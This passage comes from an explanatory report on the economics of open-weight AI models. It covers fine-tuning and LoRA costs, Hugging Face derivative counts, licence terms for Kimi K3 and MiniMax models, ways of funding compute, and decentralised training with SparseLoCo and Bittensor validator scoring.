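Even thirty attempts would cost about $220. That excludes collecting and cleaning the data, which probably takes her far more time than the training.

Volunteers can download the largest and strongest open-weight models, but few can afford to fine-tune them. Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 5,600 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Holding them in memory would take 70 H100s, and training would take more.

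Pre-training still makes sense for people who want something that companies don't offer, such as public training data or good coverage of a neglected language. It can also be worthwhile as research or as a way to learn. But volunteers otherwise have much less reason than before to reproduce closed models, and EleutherAI, which began with that aim, has since shifted towards studying and testing models.

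### Cheaper ways to change and run a model

Volunteers often avoid changing most of a model's weights at all. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the original weights stay fixed and the volunteer trains a small add-on. Take one grid of weights, W, with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns. She trains a tall, thin grid B (5,000 × 32) and a short, wide grid A (32 × 5,000), and the model then uses:

new W = W + BA

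The product BA has the same shape as W, so it can adjust every weight, but A and B together contain only 320,000 numbers, compared with 25 million in W. BA can represent only 32 independent patterns of change (its "rank"), but that is often enough. Raschka (2026), in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, describes BTL-3, a rank-32 add-on that adapts Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B for coding agents, and takes its strong benchmark results as a sign that the technique is still useful.

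Compressing a model can take even less computing power, since it often needs no further training. Meta's Muse Glimmer has about 30 billion weights, or 60 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Compressed versions fit in less than 20 gigabytes, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news story on Hugging Face's summer 2026 survey. Many of these versions use GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers with free software such as llama.cpp. The number of model repositories on Hugging Face grew by 21.5% in the first seven months of 2026, while the number that declared GGUF support grew by 464%.

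Companies leave most of this conversion work to others. Alibaba's Qwen team had published only 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026).

### What people do on Hugging Face

Hugging Face counted more than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen models in the autumn, 凤凰网 reports. The August figure was 151,448. According to the summer survey, quoted by Constellation Research, Qwen had 2.6 times as many derivatives as all of Meta's models and 4.7 times as many as Llama alone. People were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. At that rate, the total would pass 170,000 in about 100 days, so there is no sign that the work slowed in the autumn.

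Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice what Hugging Face counted that month. Alibaba may be counting models on other websites or defining a derivative more loosely.

Not all of the 170,000 derivatives are improvements. Alibaba says it has released more than 460 models, so the GGUF conversions alone come to about 60 for each, and many must duplicate one another. Some of the makers aren't volunteers, either. Unsloth, the third-largest source of models for derivatives after Qwen and Google, publishes compressed and ready-to-tune versions of other developers' models. The survey calls it a community account, but a start-up runs it. Other makers aren't people. In September, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories of all kinds on the site.

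Companies also build on one another's releases. 华尔街见闻 reports that most of the American open models above 100 billion weights that appeared between January and July 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models. The count includes compressed copies, format conversions and versions tuned for particular chips. AMD uploaded many such conversions and released no original model of that size. Nvidia, Arcee AI and Thinking Machines Lab all released large original models. The figure is better evidence that American firms find Chinese models worth adapting than that they can't make their own.

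Very few of the site's models are downloaded often. In the summer survey, 1.5% of model repositories, or about 44,000, accounted for 99.2% of downloads, and 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024) found much the same concentration when the site was far smaller. A model with few downloads isn't necessarily a failure, because someone may have made it for a single class, company or experiment.

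Downloads are also a poor count of users. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* explains that Hugging Face registers a download for any web request for a model's files. A server that fetches the same model each time it restarts can therefore add thousands of downloads. When Interconnects measures adoption by derivatives, it counts only those with more than five downloads to reduce noise. Lambert and Brand (2026) combine downloads and derivatives with other measures, such as each model's share of the market for running models, and track only about 1,500 of the main language models.

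### Communities that move on

Linåker and colleagues review research that describes developers on Hugging Face as "nomadic" because they gather around each new model and soon leave for the next. *The AI Community Building the Future?* mapped which developers had worked on the same models and found that 89% had no collaborators. In *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023), Castaño and colleagues gathered data on more than 380,000 models and sorted commit messages by purpose. Most commits aimed to improve a model's performance or presentation, whereas conventional software projects spend more effort on fixing faults and adding features.

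Both methods have limits. Someone who trains alone in her own repository looks isolated even if she uses other people's data and talks to them every day on the chat service Discord. Commit messages are often uninformative because Hugging Face supplies a default text when the user doesn't write one. In Hugging Face's spring 2026 survey, Reynolds found that specialised communities often stay engaged for longer, as one would expect of people who care about a particular language or scientific field.

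Recent releases show how quickly attention moves. Alibaba published Qwen3.8-27B on 14 August 2026, and by 16 September it was the most-liked model on Hugging Face, according to EconoTimes' *Qwen3.8-27B Reached No. 1 in Hugging Face's Most-Liked Ranking* (2026). It collected more than 13,000 likes in its first month, about two-thirds of the nearly 19,000 it had after just under three months. Alibaba has already begun to post the next generation, Qwen4, on Qwen's *Collections* page.

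Everyday use changes much more slowly. None of the 25 most-downloaded models in the summer survey dated from 2026, and 13 dated from 2022. Only one of the 25 was also on the most-liked list. People downloaded all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model for comparing the meaning of texts, 1.55 billion times in seven months. That is about 300,000 downloads per like, compared with about 60 for Kimi K3. "Nomadic" fairly describes where people talk and experiment, but users have little reason to replace a model once it is part of a working product.

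### Why improvements seldom return to the original model

Hugging Face stores models in Git, the system programmers use to track and combine changes to code, and several people can have permission to change the same model. But changes to weights don't combine reliably.

A model with only two weights, a and b, shows why. It multiplies its input by both weights, which start at 1. Two volunteers each want the output to be twice the input. One changes a to 2 and the other changes b to 2, and either change works alone. Applying both makes the output four times the input, because each change was right only if the other weight stayed at 1. Averaging the two versions' weights makes the output 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times the input, which is closer but still wrong.

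Real models have billions of weights that depend on one another in this way. Volunteers merge models, and the results can be good when the models started from the same base. But nobody can tell from the combined weights whether the model still works in Thai, so the developer has to test the whole model again, including abilities that neither volunteer meant to change.

A new model generation makes the problem worse. If the next model has grids of a different shape, a LoRA add-on for the old model won't fit. Even if the shapes match, the add-on was trained to correct the old model's weights, which the new model doesn't share. But the volunteer can reuse her data and training script to train a new add-on for a few dollars.

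A company that wants to use outside work in its next model mostly needs the data and the method, and it alone decides whether to use them. Volunteers can suggest changes through GitHub, Hugging Face's discussion pages, Discord or Reddit, but the company doesn't have to answer. It may have good reasons to refuse, for instance if it can't tell where a dataset came from.

### Free access without shared development

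Air Street Press, the publication of an investment firm, takes this to mean that open-weight models have little in common with open-source software. Its essay, written after Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, uses the programmer Eric Raymond's distinction between a "cathedral", where a small group builds software in private and releases it when it's ready, and a "bazaar", where anyone can watch the work and propose changes. Air Street Press concludes that Meta "has recreated the cathedral, it's just made access free".

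One essay contrasts Meta's Llama models with React, the company's free software for building web pages. Meta accepted outside improvements to React, added independent contributors to the core team and changed the licence in 2017 after users objected. Llama's users had no say in how it was trained or when it was released. The essay attributes much of the difference to the cost of training, reasoning that if turning source code into a working program cost hundreds of millions of dollars, few people could contribute to ordinary software either.

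The essay even calls BLOOM a cathedral with a bigger group of builders, because nobody could contribute a few layers of weights. That goes too far, since BigScience's participants helped choose the languages, the data and the design before training began, and those decisions shaped the model more than a donated layer would have. The essay also predicted that very few technology companies would use models like Llama for more than early trials, which is hard to reconcile with how firms now build on Chinese models.

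Its main point about control is still right, but plenty of outside work reaches the developers in other forms, including datasets, tests and software that they can use. Nvidia, for example, trained a commercial model partly on data from the AIMO contest, and Ai2 has learned from outside research on its models' vocabulary, the set of tokens they divide text into. Publications may be the largest channel. At the latest NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, three leading machine-learning conferences, three times as many papers used only open-weight models as used only closed ones, and the companies that trained the models can read those papers like anyone else.

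Outsiders can tell a developer more when they have more to examine, as they do with Ai2's Olmo. Ai2 (2026) announced in August that Hugging Face was roughly tripling Ai2's storage to nearly two petabytes (two million gigabytes) and lifting the usual limits on download traffic, so people can download even its largest datasets at full speed.

Building on a released model doesn't give volunteers a vote in the developer's decisions. The developer can use the findings it likes, ignore a request that thousands of users support, and stop releasing models in the series.

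### When the releases stop

If a company stops publishing weights, as Meta did for a time, the models people have already downloaded keep working. Demand for them can also continue, as it did for Llama. In the summer survey, GGUF versions of Qwen had about 39.6 million downloads a month, a little over five times as many as Llama's, so people were still downloading roughly seven million compressed Llama files a month after Meta had turned its attention elsewhere.

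Volunteers lose the next base model, and the loss grows with time because their version has no information about recent events and falls further behind new models at tasks such as coding.

Most volunteers can switch to another model family. Those who have kept their data, tests and training scripts can do so cheaply, and few are tied to one developer because they are used to moving between models. Switching is hardest for groups whose needs the alternatives don't meet. If volunteers have spent two years improving a model's Javanese and the only strong replacement splits Javanese words into meaningless fragments, a few dollars of fine-tuning won't make the replacement as good at Javanese.

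So many models derive from Qwen that Alibaba's plans matter to a great many people. If Alibaba closed its next generation, volunteers could turn to DeepSeek, Moonshot, Google, Meta or Nvidia, but several of these companies mainly publish models too large for a volunteer to adapt. Moonshot and Z.ai, the maker of GLM, release almost nothing below 70 billion parameters, while models under 1 billion account for 83% of all downloads of models whose size is known. Alibaba releases models across nearly the whole range of sizes. Volunteers could therefore lose their most convenient starting point even if other companies kept releasing stronger models.

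## How licences divide the income from open models

When a company releases a model's weights, its licence determines who can earn money from them. Copyright law normally lets only the owner of a work copy or adapt it, and a licence permits others to do so on certain conditions. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects model weights, because they are produced by a training run rather than a person. Developers write licences as if copyright applies, and a cautious business will follow them.

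The most permissive common licences, MIT and Apache 2.0, were meant for software. MIT only requires copies to keep the copyright and permission notices. Apache 2.0 also gives users permission under the contributors' patents and requires people to mark the files they change. DeepSeek V4 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 are under MIT, so a cloud company can sell access to either without paying or telling the developer.

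Other licences add terms that ban commercial use without permission, limit large users, or require users to display the model's name. Some combine these terms.

| Model | Who must display its name | Who needs separate permission |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 | Nobody | Nobody |
| Kimi K2 | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Nobody |
| Llama 3.1 | Anyone who distributes the model or offers a product containing it | Companies with over 700 million monthly users when the model came out |
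| Kimi K3 | Same as Kimi K2 | Companies that host models and have over $20 million in group revenue in 12 months |
| MiniMax M3 | All commercial users | Commercial users whose products earn over $20 million a year |
| MiniMax M2.7 | All commercial users | All commercial users |

Meta's user limit affects very few companies. Llama 3.1's licence requires permission only from companies whose products together had more than 700 million users in the month before the model's release, so a start-up that passes that number later doesn't need permission. The naming rules apply to many more people, including volunteers. Products that use Llama must display "Built with Llama", and anyone who uses Llama or its output to train a model and then publishes that model must begin its name with "Llama".

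### From Kimi K2 to Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under what it called a modified MIT licence. The text, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, is the ordinary MIT licence plus one sentence about displaying the name "Kimi K2". That sentence applies only to large companies, which could comply by adding a line to their website or app.

A year later, Moonshot AI published K3 under a stricter licence. Willison (2026) compares the two licences in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* and notes that the new one is no longer called "modified MIT". The new licence keeps the display rule and adds a rule for "Model as a Service" businesses, which let customers run or fine-tune a language model with real control over the inputs, settings or training data, for example through an API. Apps that use a model only inside particular features don't count, nor do services that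 just pass requests to someone else's model.

If such a business and its affiliates together have more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 consecutive months, it must sign an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. All their revenue counts, even if none comes from K3. The agreement must also cover every commercial use of K3 or its derivatives. A large cloud company would therefore need an agreement to put K3 in its own shopping app, while a retailer of the same size that doesn't host models would not. Internal use is exempt, as is use through Moonshot's own products or its certified partners.

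The threshold for displaying the name is much higher, at $20 million a month from a single product, or $240 million a year. The blog Interconnected calls the threshold for hosts "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that sells access to models is above it.

### Why developers want a share

Moonshot's new rule targets free riding, which means benefiting from something without sharing its cost. A host that downloads a free model pays for chips and staff but not for training, so it can charge less than the developer does. *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*, a blog post by Old Zhang's AI Learning that gives no sales figures, describes how Chinese cloud companies did this with cheap coding subscriptions. It adds that badly run copies can damage a model's reputation.

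A revenue share reduces the host's advantage. If running the model costs c for a certain amount of text and the developer takes a fraction r of the price p, the host keeps (1 − r)p. It breaks even when:

p = c / (1 − r)

If c is $4, as in the earlier example of free weights, a 30% share means the host must charge at least $5.71 to cover its costs, of which the developer gets $1.71 instead of nothing. The developer can then charge up to $5.71 for its own service before a host with the same costs can undercut it. Users pay for most of the developer's extra income through higher prices.

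In August 2026, Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of K3 revenue from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*. The talks were at an early stage, and the companies still had to settle how to check the number of tokens sold. Moonshot had already signed similar deals with some smaller platforms. The 30% isn't in the licence, which only obliges a host to negotiate after passing $20 million, according to 腾讯科技's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, a Chinese news analysis.

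K3's prices are consistent with weaker competition among hosts, though scarce chips could also keep prices high. When the weights came out, seven companies offered the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Willison found that most of them charged the same as Moonshot, which was $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. 腾讯科技 later found more than ten hosts, a few of them slightly cheaper, but saw no evidence that Moonshot had set a common price.

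Hosts contribute work of their own. DigitalOcean, one of the smaller hosts, chose its own hardware for K3 and adapted its software to run the model efficiently. Moonshot also needs the hosts, because it has too few chips to serve everyone and had to pause new sign-ups after K3's launch. According to Interconnected, its first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company switched to open weights. With the new licence, Moonshot is trying to keep the wider reach of open weights and also earn money from it.

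Interconnected argues that contracts also expose Moonshot to a new risk, because the American government could block a business deal with a Chinese company much more easily than it could stop companies from downloading free weights, which courts might treat as information. The US Treasury Secretary said in July that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist. If he did, American hosts might have to drop K3, and volunteers who use it through them would lose access.

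### The earlier case of Elasticsearch

Software companies had already run into this problem. Elastic developed the search program Elasticsearch under Apache 2.0 and made money from hosting and extra features. In 2015 Amazon began selling a hosted version of its own. Elastic responded in 2021 by offering new versions under a choice of two stricter licences. One barred companies from selling the software as a hosted service, and the other allowed this only if they published the code for the entire service.

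Amazon didn't accept either licence. It took the last version released under Apache 2.0 and developed it separately, with help from other companies, as OpenSearch. This gave Elastic a free competitor, although Elastic's revenue kept growing. In 2024 Elastic added a recognised open-source licence as a third option.

A host that dislikes K3's terms can keep selling K2 under the old licence, but it would need to do a lot of training to make K2 competitive with K3. K2 also goes out of date much faster than a search program does. Moonshot is therefore in a stronger position than Elastic was, at least with hosts whose customers want Kimi in particular.

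### Three users of Kimi K3

Here is how K3's licence would apply to three invented users.

| User | Needs an agreement? | Must display "Kimi K3"? |
|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist who fine-tunes K3 and publishes the result | No | No |
| A volunteer group that earns $600,000 a year from a small hosted service | No | No |
| A host with $25 million in yearly revenue | Yes | No, unless the product has over 100 million monthly users |

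The hobbyist only has to include Moonshot's copyright and permission notice with her model and obey the law. Her main obstacle is K3's size, since even the compact files Moonshot published take up 1,560 gigabytes.

The volunteer group runs a "Model as a Service" business, but its revenue is far below the limit. Hardware will probably be a bigger problem for it than the licence. Three servers with eight H100 chips each have 1,920 gigabytes of memory, enough for the weights and some working space. At $2.50 per chip-hour, they would cost about $526,000 a year, and the group would have to spend most of its income on chips. One user in a Hugging Face discussion overstated the problem, arguing that no company with revenue under $20 million could run K3 and that the exemption was therefore worthless.

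The group should also check who owns it, because the licence adds the revenue of "affiliates" to the group's own without defining the word. A volunteer project run by a large company's non-profit arm might therefore need an agreement even if the project itself earned very little.

The third user, the host, must sign an agreement even if K3 brings in only $1 million of its $25 million a year. At a 30% share, it would owe Moonshot $300,000 a year. To avoid signing, it can pass its customers' requests to one of Moonshot's certified partners or host a model licensed under MIT. It doesn't have to display the name, because it brings in only about $2.1 million a month.

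### MiniMax's changing terms

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, has changed its licence terms from one version to the next. It released its M1 model under Apache 2.0, according to the wiki systems-analysis.ru. It listed M2 on Hugging Face under MIT until rogeryoungh's *Update LICENSE* changed the listing to "modified-mit". Anyone who had already downloaded M2 could argue that the original terms still covered that copy, but later users would have to follow the new ones.

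MiniMax went much further with M2.7. The licence, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026*, allowed commercial use only with written permission. It wasn't clear what counted as commercial, and in a Hugging Face thread called *license*, a developer asked whether he needed permission to write a commercial app with the model's help. Old Zhang's AI Learning reports that a MiniMax employee said coding on one's own copy was "absolutely allowed and free", and that the company then added a clause to permit it. But the clause covers "personal use", which leaves some doubt about whether it applies to programmers working for a company.

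M3's licence is looser. MiniMax allows commercial use if the user displays "Built with MiniMax M3" and emails the company once. Products that earn more than $20 million a year need written permission. Unlike K3's limit, the $20 million limit counts only revenue from products that use the model, and it applies to ordinary apps as well as hosting. The licence also bans some uses, including all military use.

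A volunteer group could easily come under M3's commercial terms, because those terms explicitly cover selling access to fine-tuned versions. If the group charges members only enough to pay for chips, it's debatable whether its service is "primarily intended for" monetary compensation, so sending the email would be the safe choice.

M4, MiniMax's newest model, has no public licence yet. The company launched it on 3 December 2026 and hopes to release the weights within weeks, once safety evaluations finish, according to TrustList's *MiniMax M4* (2026). Volunteers don't yet know whether they will be able to sell what they build on it.

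### The dispute over "open source"

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) objects when companies call models with such restrictions open source, because its definition doesn't allow a licence to make users ask permission. In 2023 it rejected Meta's use of the label for Llama 2 because the licence excluded some commercial users and some purposes. K3 and M3 don't meet the definition for similar reasons.

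It is less clear whether K2's licence counts as open source. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, Maffulli (2025) asked an OSI mailing list about K2's display requirement. He headed the OSI at the time but wrote in a personal capacity and didn't ask for a formal ruling. The OSI approved a software licence with a display requirement in 2007, so having one doesn't automatically disqualify a licence. But K2's requirement applies only to large businesses, and the definition of open-source software forbids discrimination against particular groups.

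The "open source" label has practical value because it leads people to expect that they can build a business on the software without negotiating with its owner. A Hugging Face user called the terms of MiniMax's M2.7 "source available with a leash" in a complaint titled *"Open source" my ass*. MiniMax has since placed M4 at "the intelligence frontier of both Chinese and open-source models", although its weights weren't available. The testing firm Artificial Analysis lists M4 as closed for now, according to the Chinese news story *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (IT之家, 2026).

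Companies can fairly argue that training a model costs far more than writing most software, and that restricted weights are more useful to the public than none. These are good reasons to charge hosts, but not to call the release open source, since "open weight" describes it accurately. Willison credits Moonshot with consistently using that term for K3. Some users in the Hugging Face discussion reject even that term, but anyone can download the weights, whatever the licence says about selling them.

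### What volunteers gain and lose

Revenue from hosts could help volunteers by paying for the next model. If hosts sold $500 million of K3 access a year and all paid 30%, Moonshot would receive $150 million. But the licence doesn't oblige Moonshot to spend the money on open models or to publish another one. A developer that charges hosts may also lose the exemptions that EU law gives to free and open-source AI.

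Volunteers also lose some control over their own work. If a group fine-tunes K3 to write good Javanese, a large host can't sell access to the group's version until it has an agreement with Moonshot, even if the group would let anyone use it. Moonshot may collect a share of the sales, but the volunteers get nothing unless they negotiate their own payment. Compressed copies carry restrictions too. FriendliAI's *Quantized Model Summary* lists the licence for a four-bit version of M3 as "inherited from upstream model".

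Some licences also restrict how people can use a model's output, which matters to volunteers who use a strong model to write training data for a smaller one. MiniMax once barred people from using its output to improve other language models. Llama 2 had a similar rule, which Meta later relaxed, but Tencent's current licence for its Hunyuan models still has one, according to IntuitionLabs. The K3 licence doesn't restrict output, but the data company Databricks bars customers who use Kimi through its service from building competing models with the output. A volunteer who can't afford to run K3 herself may have fewer rights over its output than someone who can.

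Volunteers can avoid most of these problems by starting from a model under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence. Hosts can also switch to such models as long as DeepSeek, Z.ai and others publish strong ones, which limits how much Moonshot can charge.

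## Who pays for the computing power

A community that trains its own base model doesn't have to accept a company's licence, but somebody has to buy data-centre chips or rent them for weeks or months.

### What a large run costs

Covenant-72B, an open-weight model that came out in March 2026, gives a sense of the cost. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, report that it has 72 billion weights and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight for each token, the run took:

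6 × 72 billion weights × 1.1 trillion tokens ≈ 4.75 × 10²³ operations

An H100 that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need 330,000 hours for this. The table uses the same $2.50 an hour as the earlier fine-tuning example.

| Work | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight model | 3 | $7 |
| Pre-training Covenant-72B | 330,000 | $825,000 |
| Pre-training with 1,000 times as much compute | 330 million | $825 million |

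The last row is roughly the scale of the largest models of 2025. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that models such as xAI's Grok 4 had used about 1,000 times as much compute as the largest runs over the internet. A company with its own newer chips would pay less per operation, but the figures in the table exclude failed experiments. If 80% of the compute went to research, as in the estimates Lambert cites for leading models, Covenant-72B would have cost about $4 million in all.

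A thousand people could cover Covenant-72B's final run for $825 each, but the model in the last row would cost them $825,000 each. More volunteers can collect more data, but they don't make the training run any cheaper.

Even companies that publish weights are short of compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Community projects therefore look for someone else to pay, and each kind of payer wants something different in return.

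| Source of compute | Who pays | What the payer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Donations and public grants | Companies, individuals, taxpayers | Publicity, published research, future customers, or a model in the national language |
| A company group | Mainly the company that supplies the chips | A model that helps it sell more chips |
| A token network | People who buy the network's tokens | A token they can sell, but no special rights to the model |

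### Donated chips and public supercomputers

EleutherAI trained its best-known models on sponsors' chips. Google's TPU Research Cloud, which lends Google's own AI chips to researchers, supplied them for GPT-J in 2021. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, supplied them for GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022, and the start-up Stability AI supplied them for the Pythia models in 2023.

The sponsors had commercial reasons to help. Free models increase demand for CoreWeave's chips. Stability AI was building its own business around open models. Google expects researchers who use its free chips to share their results in papers, code or blog posts. It also gains people who can program its chips rather than Nvidia's. Marin, a project led by the Stanford professor Percy Liang that does its research in public from the start, has also used Google's free chips.

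A requirement to publish hardly burdens a community project, which wants to publish anyway. Depending on a sponsor is a bigger problem, because the sponsor decides how many chips to lend, which kind and for how long. EleutherAI, for instance, needed different training software when it moved from Google's chips to Nvidia's.

Public computing centres usually want research or a service for the country that funds them. Cyfronet, an academic computing centre in Kraków, gave SpeakLeash time on its supercomputers to train Bielik. In return, Poland got a model that writes good Polish, which foreign companies had little reason to prioritize. Early versions of Bielik started from weights that the French company Mistral had published, so Cyfronet only had to supply computing power for the additional training. BigScience's grant of time on a French supercomputer covered pre-training from scratch, but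 few projects get that much time because they compete with climate scientists, physicists and other users.

Individuals can donate computing power too. In late 2024, Prime Intellect, a start-up that rents out compute and sells training tools, organised the training of INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) lists 30 compute sponsors. They include Hugging Face and the AI company Arcee AI, but most appear only under usernames.

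The run lasted 42 days and never used more than 112 H100s at once, so it took at most 113,000 chip-hours. At $2.50 an hour, the donations were worth no more than about $280,000, or an average of $9,400 per sponsor. That average is generous for an individual, but the total is nowhere near enough to pay for a frontier model.

### Nvidia's coalition

A group of companies can raise far more. Nvidia launched the Nemotron Coalition in March 2026 with eight members, including Mistral, the coding company Cursor and the Indian developer Sarvam. Kari Briski, an Nvidia executive, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that a frontier model is "a major investment most organizations can't make alone".

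According to Nvidia's announcement (NVIDIA, 2026), the company and Mistral would develop the first base model together and train it on Nvidia's cloud service. The other members would contribute data, tests and expertise, mostly for post-training. Cursor, for example, promised test sets drawn from real programming work, and Sarvam promised help with languages and speech. The resulting model would be open and would form the basis of Nvidia's own Nemotron 4 models.

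Nvidia gets higher demand for its chips and test data that it would struggle to collect alone. The members get a base model that suits their products better, without paying for the whole training run. They also continue to build their own models.

Prime Intellect joined the coalition in June, and NVIDIA announced on 1 December that cybersecurity partners had joined too. The first model of the family, Nemotron 4 Super, should come out in early 2027. NVIDIA was also building a Nemotron 4 model with 1 trillion parameters, according to people on the project cited in BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026).

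The coalition's output may be more useful to volunteers than most company releases. Nvidia published the data, training recipe and tests along with the weights for the previous generation, Nemotron 3. But the coalition isn't community-led. Its members are companies, Nvidia owns the machines, and the launch announcement sets out no voting rights or way for outsiders to take part.

### Lambert's case for a consortium

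Lambert thinks a single sponsor, even one as rich as Nvidia, can't be relied on for long. In Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, he describes prominent departures at Qwen and Ai2 as part of a wider pattern. Meta had already shifted its attention away from Llama, and he doubts that Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai can keep paying for ever larger training runs.

Lambert argues that as models improve, a company can earn more by selling access to its best one, so it gives up more revenue by releasing the weights. Training a competitive model is also starting to cost billions of dollars rather than millions. He expects many companies to keep releasing small models, but fewer and fewer to release models near the frontier. Businesses that depend on open weights will then have a reason to pay for them together.

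He gives three reasons why Nvidia might stop:

- Nemotron could become good enough to compete with Nvidia's largest customers.
- Those customers could design their own chips, leaving Nvidia with less money to give away.
- Nvidia could do so well that it prefers to keep its best model for itself.

A consortium would spread the cost. Lambert suggests that a member might pay a tenth of the price of a frontier model, or a fiftieth if enough companies join. In return, the member could influence decisions such as the model's size, or get early access.

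Open models are hard to fund because a company can download one without paying. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model costs $1 billion and is worth $60 million to each of 50 companies. Each could pay a $20 million share and still come out $40 million ahead. But if one company drops out, it saves $20 million and the other 49 pay only about $400,000 more each, so the model probably still gets made. Paying makes sense for a company only if the influence and early access it gets in return are worth $20 million, or if its departure would cause others to leave.

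Lambert himself worries that a group that tries to please every member may lack the focus needed to train a good model. In the comments on the essay, one reader argued that members would first have to agree on who governs the consortium and how to pool intellectual property, and that earlier attempts had failed over these issues. Another expected laboratories to keep their most valuable ideas, such as more efficient training methods, to themselves and contribute only what they could spare.

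Mistral shows why this last concern is reasonable. It is the coalition's main pre-training partner, but in October 2026 it also released its own 1 trillion-parameter model, Mistral Large 4 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). A company in that position has to decide which ideas go into the shared model and which into its own. Mistral made the weights of its own model public too, so competition between members doesn't always mean less openness.

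Since Lambert wrote, Moonshot, Meta and Amazon have released strong open-weight models without a consortium, and Moonshot has started to charge companies that host its model. So the shortage he expects has not arrived yet, though he said it would take years.

### One model on many owners' machines

A third approach is to combine chips that belong to different people in different places. In ordinary training, each chip works on its own batch of text, and the chips then exchange results before the next step. Connections within a data centre are fast enough for this, but the links between INTELLECT-1's machines were about a thousand times slower. Epoch AI calculates that training a model like DeepSeek V3 in the ordinary way over a typical home connection would take 5,000 years.

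Large companies also split training between sites, but they own all the machines and can pay for fast links. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from community training over the internet, in which nobody controls all the machines.

The solution is to communicate less. Google DeepMind researchers showed in 2023, with a method called DiLoCo, that machines could train separately for up to 500 steps between exchanges and lose little quality. Covenant-72B used a later version, SparseLoCo, which also compresses what the machines send. One round works like this:

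1. Every participant starts with an identical copy of the model and a share of the training text.
2. Her machine trains its copy for 30 steps, which takes about 20 minutes, without contacting anyone.
3. It compares the new weights with the old ones to find how much each weight has changed.
4. It picks out the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096, rounds them and uploads them to online storage.
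5. Every machine downloads the chosen participants' changes, averages them and applies the average to the old weights. All the copies are then identical again.

The machine saves most of each change it doesn't send and adds it to the next round's changes. Suppose it can send only one change per round, and training calls for raising weight A by 10 units and weight B by 4. It sends the change to A and carries over 95% of the change to B, or 3.8 units. If the next round calls for 2 more units for A and 4 for B, the total for B is 7.8, so the machine sends the change to B. Small but consistent changes therefore reach the shared model eventually.

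Each change in the upload takes 14 bits, 2 for its size and 12 to identify the weight. A block of 4,096 weights has 64 changes, so it needs 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of the usual 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, about 146 times less. An upload for the whole model is about 2 gigabytes, and the machine sends it only once every 30 steps.

With 20 participants, exchanging updates took 70 seconds on average, so the chips spent 94.5% of the time training. For INTELLECT-1, the figure was 83% when its machines were spread across three continents, even though they exchanged updates only every 100 steps.

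Lidin and colleagues report this result for machines that download at up to 500 megabits a second, a speed that many homes have. But at that speed, downloading the updates from 19 other participants, about 37 gigabytes in total, would take ten minutes. The figures are consistent if the limit applies to each of a machine's eight chips, for a total of 4 gigabits a second, so participants probably needed a data-centre connection.

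Training the copies separately also makes the model worse, because they drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI notes that going from one machine to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase did the same, a network of 10,000 machines would need about six times as much compute as a data centre to reach the same result. Nobody has tested these methods at anything like that scale.

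### How a network scores and pays participants

A project open to strangers has to assume that some will cheat. INTELLECT-1 avoided this problem by accepting only approved participants. Covenant-72B let anyone with suitable hardware join and paid participants through Bittensor, a network that runs on a blockchain (a shared public ledger). Bittensor creates new tokens and distributes them to people who do useful work. Participants can sell the tokens to pay for their chips, so the money ultimately comes from token buyers.

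A program called the validator determines whose work counts. It checks that participants are online and have the current version of the model. For some participants in each round, it also measures how well the model predicts a small sample of text before and after applying their update. Updates that improve the predictions score higher. Because a single test depends partly on luck, the validator keeps a long-term ranking of all participants.

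A participant could try to get paid without training by copying someone else's update. To catch this, the validator tests each update on the text it assigned to that participant and on other text. Training on the assigned text should improve the model most on that text. A copied update lacks this advantage, and the copier gets a negative score if it improves the model more on the other text. A copier could pass one test by luck but would struggle to keep a high ranking.

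To limit sabotage, the program also scales down unusually large updates. With 20 contributors, a malicious update that passes the other checks then makes up about a twentieth of the average, whatever its original size.

On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the network used updates from 16.9 of them. About 31% of submissions went unused, partly because the network deliberately keeps spare participants ready to replace anyone who leaves, which a data centre wouldn't need to pay for.

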